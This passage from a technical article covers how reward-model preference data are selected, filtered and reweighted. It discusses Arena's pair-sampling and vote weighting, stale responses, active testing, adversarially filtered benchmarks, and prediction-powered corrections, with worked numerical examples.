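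Retrieval takes the nearest pairs in strict order, so nobody could reweight these data to represent the original pool. The dataset documentation described in the paper consists of licence, attribution and usage files.

### A filter that depends on the label

In the second stage, the researchers applied the best reward model from the first stage to the rest of the 40 million pairs. They kept an existing label without rechecking it if the model gave it a probability above 0.5, so even weak agreement was enough. Language models judged the remaining pairs. The researchers also used another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, to check the original labels. The finished dataset has 26 million pairs.

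Because this filter depends on the labels, it changes how often each kind of response is preferred as well as the mixture of pairs. Suppose 1,000 similar pairs have one label each, and people prefer the more detailed response 70% of the time. If the filtering models always score the more detailed response higher, the filter keeps 700 labels and removes or reverses the other 300. A new model would then be trained on a unanimous preference instead of a 70 to 30 split. Importance weights based on the pair cannot correct this, because the filter never keeps a label favouring the less detailed response.

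Many of the rejected labels were wrong. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its reversals. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

### Twelve backbones but no random baseline

Seven of the eight released reward models were trained on the 26 million pairs alone. The eighth, which had the same backbone (the pretrained starting model) as one of the others, Llama 8B, was also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, which raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then tried five more backbones. The table gives average scores on seven reward-model benchmarks for models trained without the reversed pairs.

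| Backbone family | Up to 2 billion parameters | 3 to 4 billion | 7 to 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 70.9 (0.6B), 75.2 (1.7B) | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 72.3 (1B) | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 74.0 (2B) | – | 82.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 76.3 (1B) | 77.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | – | – | 75.4 |

Ten of the twelve models beat the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8. The data are useful to many models that took no part in selecting them, but the scores do not show whether the selection helped or hurt any of them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the Qwen3 model of the same size by 6.5 points. This could be because Llama is a better starting point for a reward model, or because the selected pairs suit it better.

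The paper's ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, mostly test the effect of the labels. After eight rounds on an early version of the data, a reward model trained on the accumulated pairs with their original labels scored 72.2. Filtering out bad labels raised the score to 79.0, and also reversing the wrong ones raised it to 83.0. Filtering without human guidance reached only 74.2. All these versions started from the same accumulated pairs, so the gains come from better labels.

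In one ablation, "adaptive retrieval" of the human-labelled examples placed in the judges' instructions improved the average score by 0.9 points. The pairs being judged came from a random sample of the pool, and no experiment compared random pairs with pairs retrieved for their resemblance to errors.

A test of reuse would need a random sample of the same size as the selected data, drawn from the same pool and labelled by the same judges, with several backbones trained on each set. In a budgeting example, Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume that a label from language models guided by human examples costs 5 cents. At that price, labelling 100,000 random pairs would cost only about $5,000. A difference in scores between the two sets would have to exceed about half a point to mean much, since reward models trained on three subsets with similar task mixtures scored up to 0.6 points apart.

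### How Arena chooses which models to compare

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. It had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026 (Arena, 2026). A user types any prompt, the platform selects two models to answer it anonymously, and the user votes for the better response.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give the original sampling rule. It favours the two models for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty about how often one beats the other:

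P(pair of models) is proportional to s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of votes on that pair of models so far, and s is the estimated standard deviation of the quantity being averaged. If two pairs have the same s, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 400. The platform also concentrated votes on models of similar strength, because the results between them were more uncertain.

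To stop this from distorting the ranking, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's Bradley-Terry loss by the probability of drawing that pair of models, so that every pair counts equally. This is the same inverse weighting that corrects an average. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that, without the weights, different sampling rules can lead to different rankings even with unlimited votes if the Bradley-Terry formula does not fit people's preferences.

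Chiang and colleagues compared the active rule with random sampling in a simulation based on 213,576 past votes. The active rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a chosen precision, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed with random sampling. But for the Bradley-Terry scores that determine the ranking, the active rule needed 16,400 votes, only 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed with random sampling. Because the simulated votes came from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, the simulation could not reveal problems caused by preferences that the model fails to capture.

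Arena now samples models more uniformly. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated in April), public models typically have an equal chance of being selected, though some, such as new or leading models, are sampled more often. Unreleased models may be compared only with public ones.

Arena also states in the policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. This claim is too strong, because reweighting cannot replace comparisons that had no chance of happening. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena sampled proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. Weights can correct for the unequal sampling but not for the removals. If Arena removes one model before adding another, their relative scores depend entirely on comparisons involving other models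 and on the Bradley-Terry formula.

Even with so many votes, the rankings can be imprecise. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have had any rank from 1 to 29, according to the leaderboard's uncertainty estimates, which Sargent and colleagues cite.

### Choosing models and choosing prompts

Arena's rule harms measurement much less than selecting individual preference pairs for their small margins would. Users supply the prompts after the platform has chosen two models, so the votes still reflect what Arena's users ask. Those users may not be typical, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

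Selecting prompts by uncertainty would change the measured win rate between two models. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of eight topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge responses from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. It averaged 70% over all eight topics and 57% over the three with the closest results. A collector who chose prompts likely to produce near-ties would label many requests for films and travel plans and would greatly underestimate GPT-4's lead.

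Choosing which models to compare can still bias other measurements. If a reward model agrees with fewer of the votes between closely matched models, sampling those pairs more often lowers its raw accuracy. Weighting the votes by model pair gives an estimate of its accuracy under uniform sampling, provided that every pair appears in the data.

### What the released votes record

Arena has published only a small part of its votes. Its 2023 release contains 33,000 conversations, each with both models' names, the vote, an anonymised user ID, language and moderation tags, and a timestamp. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 more votes and lists its key fields as the winner, the conversations, the order of votes within a session, and topic tags. Neither list includes the probability that the two models would be drawn as a pair.

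This omission is less serious for Arena's ranking than it would be for most actively selected data. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the platform began weighting votes inversely to how often the models appear in July 2025, using counts instead of logged probabilities. Anyone with the model names can make similar counts. The basic example in LMArena's published ranking code produces a leaderboard from three columns, one for each of the two models and one for the winner. A dataset selected by reward-model margins is harder to correct, because the text of a pair does not show what margin the selector gave it.

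Using the counts from a release to correct scores adjusts only for the mix of models in that release. The 140,000 votes equal less than 0.2% of the total that Arena had reported by June 2026, and a later user cannot tell from the counts whether those votes are representative. The corrected scores are also less precise, and Arena reported wider confidence intervals after the change.

Some selection happens within conversations. After a vote, a user can ask a follow-up question, and the winning response becomes part of the context for two newly drawn models. About 30% of the votes that LMArena analysed for the 2025 release were follow-ups. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models, which did better when the earlier response came from another Gemini model. A model's result therefore depends partly on which model won the previous round, which counts of model pairs do not capture.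 LMArena recorded each vote's position in the conversation, so users of the data can drop the follow-ups.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it began counting those votes. These prompts tend to be longer and harder. Voters favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena estimates both effects when it fits the Bradley-Terry model. To do the same, users of a future release would need to know which votes came from these chats.

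Other developers also use the released votes for training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets. The model trained on an Arena release of 100,000 votes had the highest accuracy, 69.4%, on a separate benchmark of Arena votes. But its average over all seven benchmarks was nearly eight points below the best model's. The datasets differ in size and in who labelled them, so selection need not be the reason for these results. Votes from one platform may be best suited to predicting other votes on that platform.

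### Responses from old policies

Preference data also become outdated because the stored responses come from older policies, and this happens even to a random sample. When a new reward model does badly on current responses, this effect is easy to confuse with the effect of selecting data by model uncertainty.

Suppose such a model reaches 70% accuracy on current responses after training on random pairs of current responses, 64% after training on random old pairs, and 62% after training on old pairs that a selector chose. Using old pairs lowers accuracy by six points, and using the selector lowers it by two more. Reweighting the selected pairs with perfect records of the selection could recover at most those two points, because it cannot add responses that did not exist when the old pairs were collected.

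The newest evidence is encouraging but comes from a task with checkable answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward based on an AI judge over 100 steps of training a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B. The reward was supposed to equal the probability that an answer was correct, and an answer key showed which of the 25,600 answers in each run were correct. The judge had not been calibrated on any of these answers. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge. But 100 training steps change a policy much less than switching to a new generation of model, and most preference data have no answer key.

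Sometimes even the preferred response in an old pair is worse than what the new model would write. *StalePO* (2026) describes this problem in machine translation, where professionals correct a system's output and the corrected version becomes the preferred response. Because they edit the text instead of translating from scratch, their corrections keep much of the old system's wording. After a few years of progress, the current model's translations can be better than those corrections on most aspects of quality, though still worse on a few.

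The paper calls a dataset stale for a policy if this is true of a substantial share of its examples. Training the policy to imitate the preferred translations would then make it worse in most respects, but the comparisons can still be informative because they show what the editor improved. The same data could be stale for a strong model and useful for a weak one.

Reward models face a related problem during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a fixed reward model becomes easier to exploit once the policy's responses no longer resemble the reward model's training data. To address this, it updates the reward model on the policy's latest responses. The reward model scores each response against others, sets aside the ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest as positive or negative examples. This needs no new human labels, but a reward model that confidently prefers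 a bad response would presumably reinforce its own mistake.

The most direct measurements come from *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which reports on repeated improvements to chat models in production. The developers collected preferences in batches, retrained the reward model as each batch arrived, and tested earlier reward models on later batches. The earlier models were about 55–60% accurate for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

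On all the batches up to 29 December 2024, the reward model of that date was more accurate than the 23 September model, at 74.6% against 65.2% for static chats and 65.0% against 57.3% for interactive ones. Accuracy on the earlier batches improved little, which suggests that the new labels mainly taught the model about the new data. The policy may not be the only cause of the drop, since prompts and annotators can also change between batches, and two responses from a better policy may be harder to tell apart.

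More labels on old responses may not solve the problem, which Ackermann and colleagues trace to covariate shift in a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Such a model steers the policy in a partly wrong direction, and the policy may never become the best one, even with unlimited labels and training.

Stored responses can still train a good reward model for current use if the labels are good enough. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on their best-labelled data, then used it to train a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. The policy's average score over four benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9. Using an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size instead lowered the average from 33.2 to 31.6. Both reward models had learned from stored responses, so the age of the responses alone cannot explain the difference. However, Llama-3.1-8B dates from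 2024, and the experiment does not show how well the reward model trained on the best-labelled data would judge a much stronger policy.

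## Experiments on evaluating models with selected comparisons

An evaluator can use stored preference pairs to test any model that scores responses. A reward model or AI judge ranks the two responses in each pair, and the evaluator counts how often its choice matches the annotator's. This gives an agreement rate for the whole dataset or for one category, such as programming. The evaluator can test a DPO policy the same way using its implicit rewards, but the result does not show how good the policy's own responses are.

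A new policy's win rate against another model depends on responses that nobody has labelled, so evaluators need either new human labels or a judge they trust. Stored pairs can help them check the judge. Suppose people prefer the new policy's response 60% of the time, and the judge picks the other response in one comparison in five, regardless of which one people prefer. The judged win rate would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. An evaluator who knew the judge's error rate could correct this, but an error rate measured on old responses may not hold for new ones.

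### Active testing

Most research on active selection concerns training data, but Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) applied it to test data in *Active Testing*. They introduced the method described earlier, in which evaluators draw examples in proportion to the loss that a surrogate model predicts and weight the results with LURE.

When evaluators measure a reward model's error rate, the expected loss on a pair is the surrogate's probability that the annotator will disagree with the reward model. If the reward model prefers A and the surrogate gives a 90% chance that the annotator will too, the expected loss is 0.1. If the surrogate gives a 5% chance, the expected loss is 0.95, and evaluators are over nine times as likely to draw the pair. Active testing can therefore find pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly by a wide margin, which small-margin selection misses.

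Kossen and colleagues tested image classifiers trained on 50,000 images, using ensembles of similar networks as surrogates. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it needed about half as many.

The choice of surrogate greatly affected the estimates. In a smaller experiment with 250 training images, the researchers selected test images by the tested network's own entropy, and the estimates were worse than with random sampling. They suspect that the network's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. The best surrogate for that network was a random forest, a quite different type of model that needs much less compute. Its mistakes differed from the network's, so it could reveal errors that the network made with high confidence.

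Selecting by BALD, the measure of ensemble disagreement, also worked less well than selecting by entropy in a test on clothing images. BALD ignores lasting disagreement among people, which makes sense for training but not for measurement, because pairs that divide people still add to a reward model's error rate. Pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement to train a reward model may therefore be an inefficient test set, even with perfect records of how they were selected.

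Berrada and colleagues reduced the computation needed for active testing by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retraining it. Their surrogates lowered the error of loss estimates for Llama 2 by about a third. Small models from other families worked as surrogates for testing Llama 2, and Llama 2 worked as a surrogate for testing the newer Gemma 3. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, active testing still beat random sampling in most settings, but not in the hardest setting.

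They also tried selecting by the surrogate's entropy alone, without running the target model on the pool. This still worked well for a 70-billion-parameter target with a 7-billion-parameter surrogate. The result is encouraging for reuse because the selection doesn't depend on the target, but they tried it on only one target model.

### A successor with different mistakes

In the earlier four-pair pool, sampling pairs in a way that suited one model gave an imprecise estimate for another, even with correct weighting. The same can happen when a new reward model makes different mistakes from the one it replaces.

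In an invented example, half the pool is mathematics pairs and half is chat pairs. The old reward model makes most of its errors in mathematics, so evaluators who can label 900 pairs get the most precise estimate by labelling 700 mathematics pairs and 200 chat pairs. The new reward model is good at mathematics but bad at chat.

| | Old reward model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on mathematics | 40% | 2% |
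| Error rate on chat | 2% | 40% |
| Error rate on the whole pool | 21% | 21% |
| Standard error with 900 random labels | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error with the selected labels, weighted | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Random labels that would be as precise | about 1,500 | about 540 |

Each chat label has 3.5 times the weight of a mathematics label. The old model rarely errs on chat, so this weighting adds little noise to its estimate. The successor's estimate is much noisier because nearly all of its errors are on the few, heavily weighted chat labels.

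Noisy preference labels reduce both the gain for the old model and the loss for its successor, because no reward model agrees with 98% of annotators. If the error rates were 40% and 10%, the best 900 labels for the old model would be worth about 1,080 random labels when evaluating that model and 870 when evaluating the successor. Evaluators would gain little by tailoring the test to one model.

### Selected labels combined with predictions

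Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model's predictions for every example as well as the labels that people supply. Their estimate of an average is

average over the pool of [prediction + (Q/p) × (label − prediction)]

where p is the example's selection probability and Q is 1 if it receives a label and 0 otherwise. As in Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' method, the labels correct the predictions. Zrnic and Candès derive confidence intervals that are valid in large samples.

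The part of the variance that depends on selection is proportional to the pool average of

(label − prediction)² × (1/p − 1)

Evaluators should therefore label most often where they expect the predictions to be wrong, and again mix in some uniform sampling to keep p from becoming tiny.

They tested the method on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, and report that it can save over 80% of the labels that ordinary random sampling needs. That saving comes from both the predictions and the selection. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the same predictions but samples uniformly, is the fairer comparison for judging selection alone.

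The variance formula suggests a way to reuse selected labels across many reward models. Suppose we use an AI judge's choice on each pair to predict whether a reward model agrees with people. When the judge and the annotator agree, the prediction is correct. When they disagree, the reward model matches only one of them, so the prediction is wrong and the error is either 1 or −1. The squared error on each pair is therefore the same for every reward model.

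Labels concentrated where the judge is unreliable should therefore be about equally efficient for testing any reward model, including one built later. Whoever evaluates the later model would need the judge's choices for the whole pool and the logged selection probabilities. This is a deduction from the formula, and an experiment would be needed to show how much it helps in practice.

### Selection against a simpler design

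Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct tests on human preferences in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took 648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3, hid the human labels, and revealed them only for the pairs each method selected. They aimed to estimate how often people preferred a designated response, or how that rate differed between two groups of opponents. Two AI judges from the Mistral and Qwen families scored every pair.

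The baseline sorted the pairs into ten bins by the judge's score, labelled the same share of each bin at random, and combined the bin averages. With a quarter of the pool labelled, its mean squared error was 7% to 38% lower than that of sampling without score bins.

More elaborate methods added little:

- The best possible linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 3.5%. Without bins, correction gave nearly the same benefit as binning, so the two use much the same information.
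- Labelling more pairs in bins where the judge's scores implied more variable preferences changed the error by between −7% and +4%. The best result was on HelpSteer3 with Qwen, where even a perfect choice of how many pairs to label in each bin would have reduced the error by only 11%.
- Spending some labels on a pilot sample to learn where preferences vary beat the judge-based allocation in only one of eight settings, even after the researchers moderated the learned allocation.

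The same study included 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. People had judged whether the evidence supported each answer. RobustASI, a later version of Zrnic and Candès's approach, beat its own uniform-sampling control on 18 systems but beat the ten-bin baseline on only four. Comparing active selection only with uniform sampling can therefore make it look better than it is.

Confident mistakes again caused the worst failure. For one system, the judge gave nearly perfect scores to a bin of answers that people accepted only 77% of the time. The allocation rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5, and the error in the overall estimate rose by 72%.

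Better estimates for individual systems did not always give a better ranking. At 250 labels per system, the judge-based allocation improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems but identified the best system less often than the baseline did (97.2% of repetitions, compared with 99.1%). At 100 labels, it chose the wrong system as best 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the baseline.

The ten-bin design is also the easiest to reuse. Every pair is nearly equally likely to be labeled, so later users can take a plain average for any reward model without a record of the judge's scores.

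Selection probabilities matter much more when collectors sample unevenly. Sargent and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of ten language models with 10,000 comparisons per run, using a reward model in place of human voters. They measured coverage, which is how often nominal 90% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two models' Bradley-Terry scores. The table shows coverage for the pair of models where it was worst.

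| How the platform chose two models to compare | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly those with small score gaps | 50% | 87% |
| Arena's original rule | 88% | 88% |
| A rule favouring leading models, based on Arena's 2025 policy | 72% | 88% |

Arena's original rule did little harm here because it sampled the pairs of models almost evenly. Adding predictions from a group of AI judges to the weighted estimates reduced the estimates' mean squared error by 30% to 36%. Intervals based only on the judges' predictions failed almost completely, with coverage of 0% for the worst pair under every rule.

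Selection also helped identify the best model in this simulation. When the platform focused on models that might still be the best, the winner could be correctly certified from the weighted human votes in 52% of runs, compared with 38% under uniform sampling. Adding the judges' predictions raised this to 74%. But the voters were simulated with a reward model, and real people are less consistent.

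### Test sets built from one model's errors

Some benchmark designers deliberately select difficult examples to keep a test useful after models master the easy ones. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects model rankings, using 18 language models and four datasets on language inference and commonsense reasoning.

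One model at a time served as the adversary. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations and removed the test examples that most of these classifiers got right. They then tested separately fine-tuned copies of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

The remaining examples were much harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

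Filtering penalised the adversary most. A model's rank never improved on a test set filtered with its own base model, and almost every model that could fall in rank did, usually by several places. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary, especially when the adversary was strong. On two datasets, scores after filtering were so close that small differences could reorder the models.

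A reward-model benchmark built from one model's errors would have the same problem. Suppose three reward models each agree with people on 80% of the pool, and the designers keep only the pairs that the first model ranks wrongly. The first model scores 0%, and a second model whose errors are unrelated to the first's scores 80%. If the third model shares the first's pretrained backbone and also ranks 60% of these pairs wrongly, it scores 40%. The three models would get very different scores even though they are equally accurate on the full pool.

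Disagreement among people makes this worse. Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries left more examples on which annotators disagreed. In the earlier filtering example, 70% of people preferred the more detailed response. If a reward model always chose that response and we kept only its errors, only the minority's labels would remain, and any other model that had learned the majority's preference would score zero on them. Collecting several labels per pair and testing whether a model predicts how people split would avoid this.

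Selecting pairs by small margins is less extreme because the collectors choose them before seeing the labels, but raw averages on such data can still misrank two reward models.

Hard test sets are still useful for finding where a model fails and for separating strong models that score almost the same on ordinary data. Suppose two reward models are both always right on the same 95% of pairs, but on the remaining hard pairs one is right 40% of the time and the other 60%. Their overall accuracies are 97% and 98%. With 500 random pairs, the expected difference is 1 point with a standard error of about 0.7, so chance could easily hide it. With 500 hard pairs, the expected difference is 20 points with a standard error of about 3, which is too large to attribute to chance.

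Phang and colleagues also found that stronger models still tended to do better on the two filtered commonsense datasets. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a test is. For preference data, evaluators could report accuracy on hard pairs separately from accuracy on a representative sample, and choose the hard pairs with a model that is not being ranked.

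### Repairing the estimate with a random sample

Evaluators may receive selected pairs without the selection probabilities, or find that much of the pool had no chance of being selected. They can still estimate a reward model's accuracy if they can collect a few more labels and have the original pool or a new one from the population they care about.

1. Obtain a prediction of people's preference for every pair in the pool. The predictions can come from an AI judge or from a model trained on the selected pairs.
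2. Calculate how often the reward model agrees with these predictions across the whole pool.
3. Draw a small random sample from the whole pool, giving every pair the same chance, and have people label it.
4. On that sample, subtract the reward model's agreement with the predictions from its agreement with people. Add the difference to the figure from step 2.

This method applies prediction-powered inference to an agreement rate. The evaluators must fix the predictions before they see the new labels. They also need a new pool if the reward model was trained on pairs from the old one.

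Suppose a pool contains 20,000 pairs, and the collectors label the 5,000 with the smallest margins. A reward model agrees with people on 60% of those 5,000. The evaluators then label a random sample of 400 pairs.

| | Whole pool | Random sample of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model agrees with the AI judge | 81% | 80% (320 pairs) |
| Reward model agrees with people | Unknown | 75% (300 pairs) |

The correction is 75 − 80 = −5 points, so the estimate is 81 − 5 = 76%. The raw figure of 60% from the selected pairs was far too low.

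For the confidence interval, suppose the judge and the annotators disagree on 40 of the 400 pairs. The reward model agrees with the judge on 30 of them and with the annotators on 10. The correction is the average of 30 values of −1, 10 of +1 and 360 of 0. Its variance per pair is 40/400 − 0.05² = 0.0975, which gives a standard error of √(0.0975/400) = 1.6 points. The 95% interval is 76% ± 3.1 points, or about 73% to 79%.

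The random sample alone would give 75 ± 4.2. With the judge's predictions, 400 labels therefore give an estimate as precise as nearly 770 labels would without them. But this judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs, which is unusually high for preference data. With 80% agreement, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, no better than with the random sample alone. Evaluators with a weaker judge should apply only part of the correction or, as Liu, Zou and colleagues' results suggest, use the judge's scores to sort the pool into bins before sampling.

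The 5,000 old labels can also contribute directly, provided the evaluators know which pairs they belong to and the reward model did not train on them. The evaluators count those pairs as they are and draw the random sample only from the other 15,000. Liu, Zou and colleagues include an estimator of this kind for pilot labels, and it stays unbiased even when earlier labels determined what to sample next. If the reward model agrees with people on 325 of 400 pairs from the remainder, its accuracy on the pool is

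(5,000 × 60% + 15,000 × 81.25%) / 20,000 = 75.9%

The 95% interval is ±2.9 points without using a judge. The old labels are useful here because they cover a quarter of the pool. If they covered only 1%, they would hardly narrow the interval. The method also assumes that the old and new annotators applied the same standards.

A random sample of 400 pairs is too small for accurate results by category. A category that makes up 5% of the pool would supply only about 20 pairs, with a standard error near 10 points. Evaluators who need such results should sample more heavily from small categories and log the sampling probabilities.

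### Weights estimated by a classifier

Evaluators can estimate the missing weights without buying new labels by training a classifier to tell selected pairs from pairs drawn at random from the pool. If the training data has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a pair probability s of coming from the selected set, the pair's estimated weight is (1 − s)/s. This estimates the density ratio, which is how common such pairs are in the pool relative to the selected data.

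In the earlier pool of 1,000, a perfect classifier would give an easy pair s = 0.26 and a hard pair s = 0.78. These values yield the correct weights, 2.8 and 0.28, which would bring reward model A's measured accuracy from 70% back to 88%.

The method works only if the classifier can recognise the features that determined selection, and the selector's margin may be hard to infer from a pair's text. A classifier that could not tell the two groups apart would give every pair s = 0.5 and a weight of 1, leaving the accuracy at 70%. Evaluators who still have the selector can use its margins as an input to the classifier, but if the selector changed between rounds, the final version's margins may not match those that determined the earlier selections.

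A classifier cannot supply labels for a region that the collectors never sampled. Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit for LURE. If the collectors had labelled only hard pairs, any weighted average of the labels would put A's accuracy near 60%. A random sample from the whole pool includes easy pairs, so it can correct the error.

The classifier can still help evaluators choose which new pairs to label. Pool pairs with s close to zero have almost no similar pairs in the selected data. Evaluators could draw extra random pairs from that group, record the higher selection probability, and check whether the reward model's accuracy on them differs from the classifier-weighted estimate.
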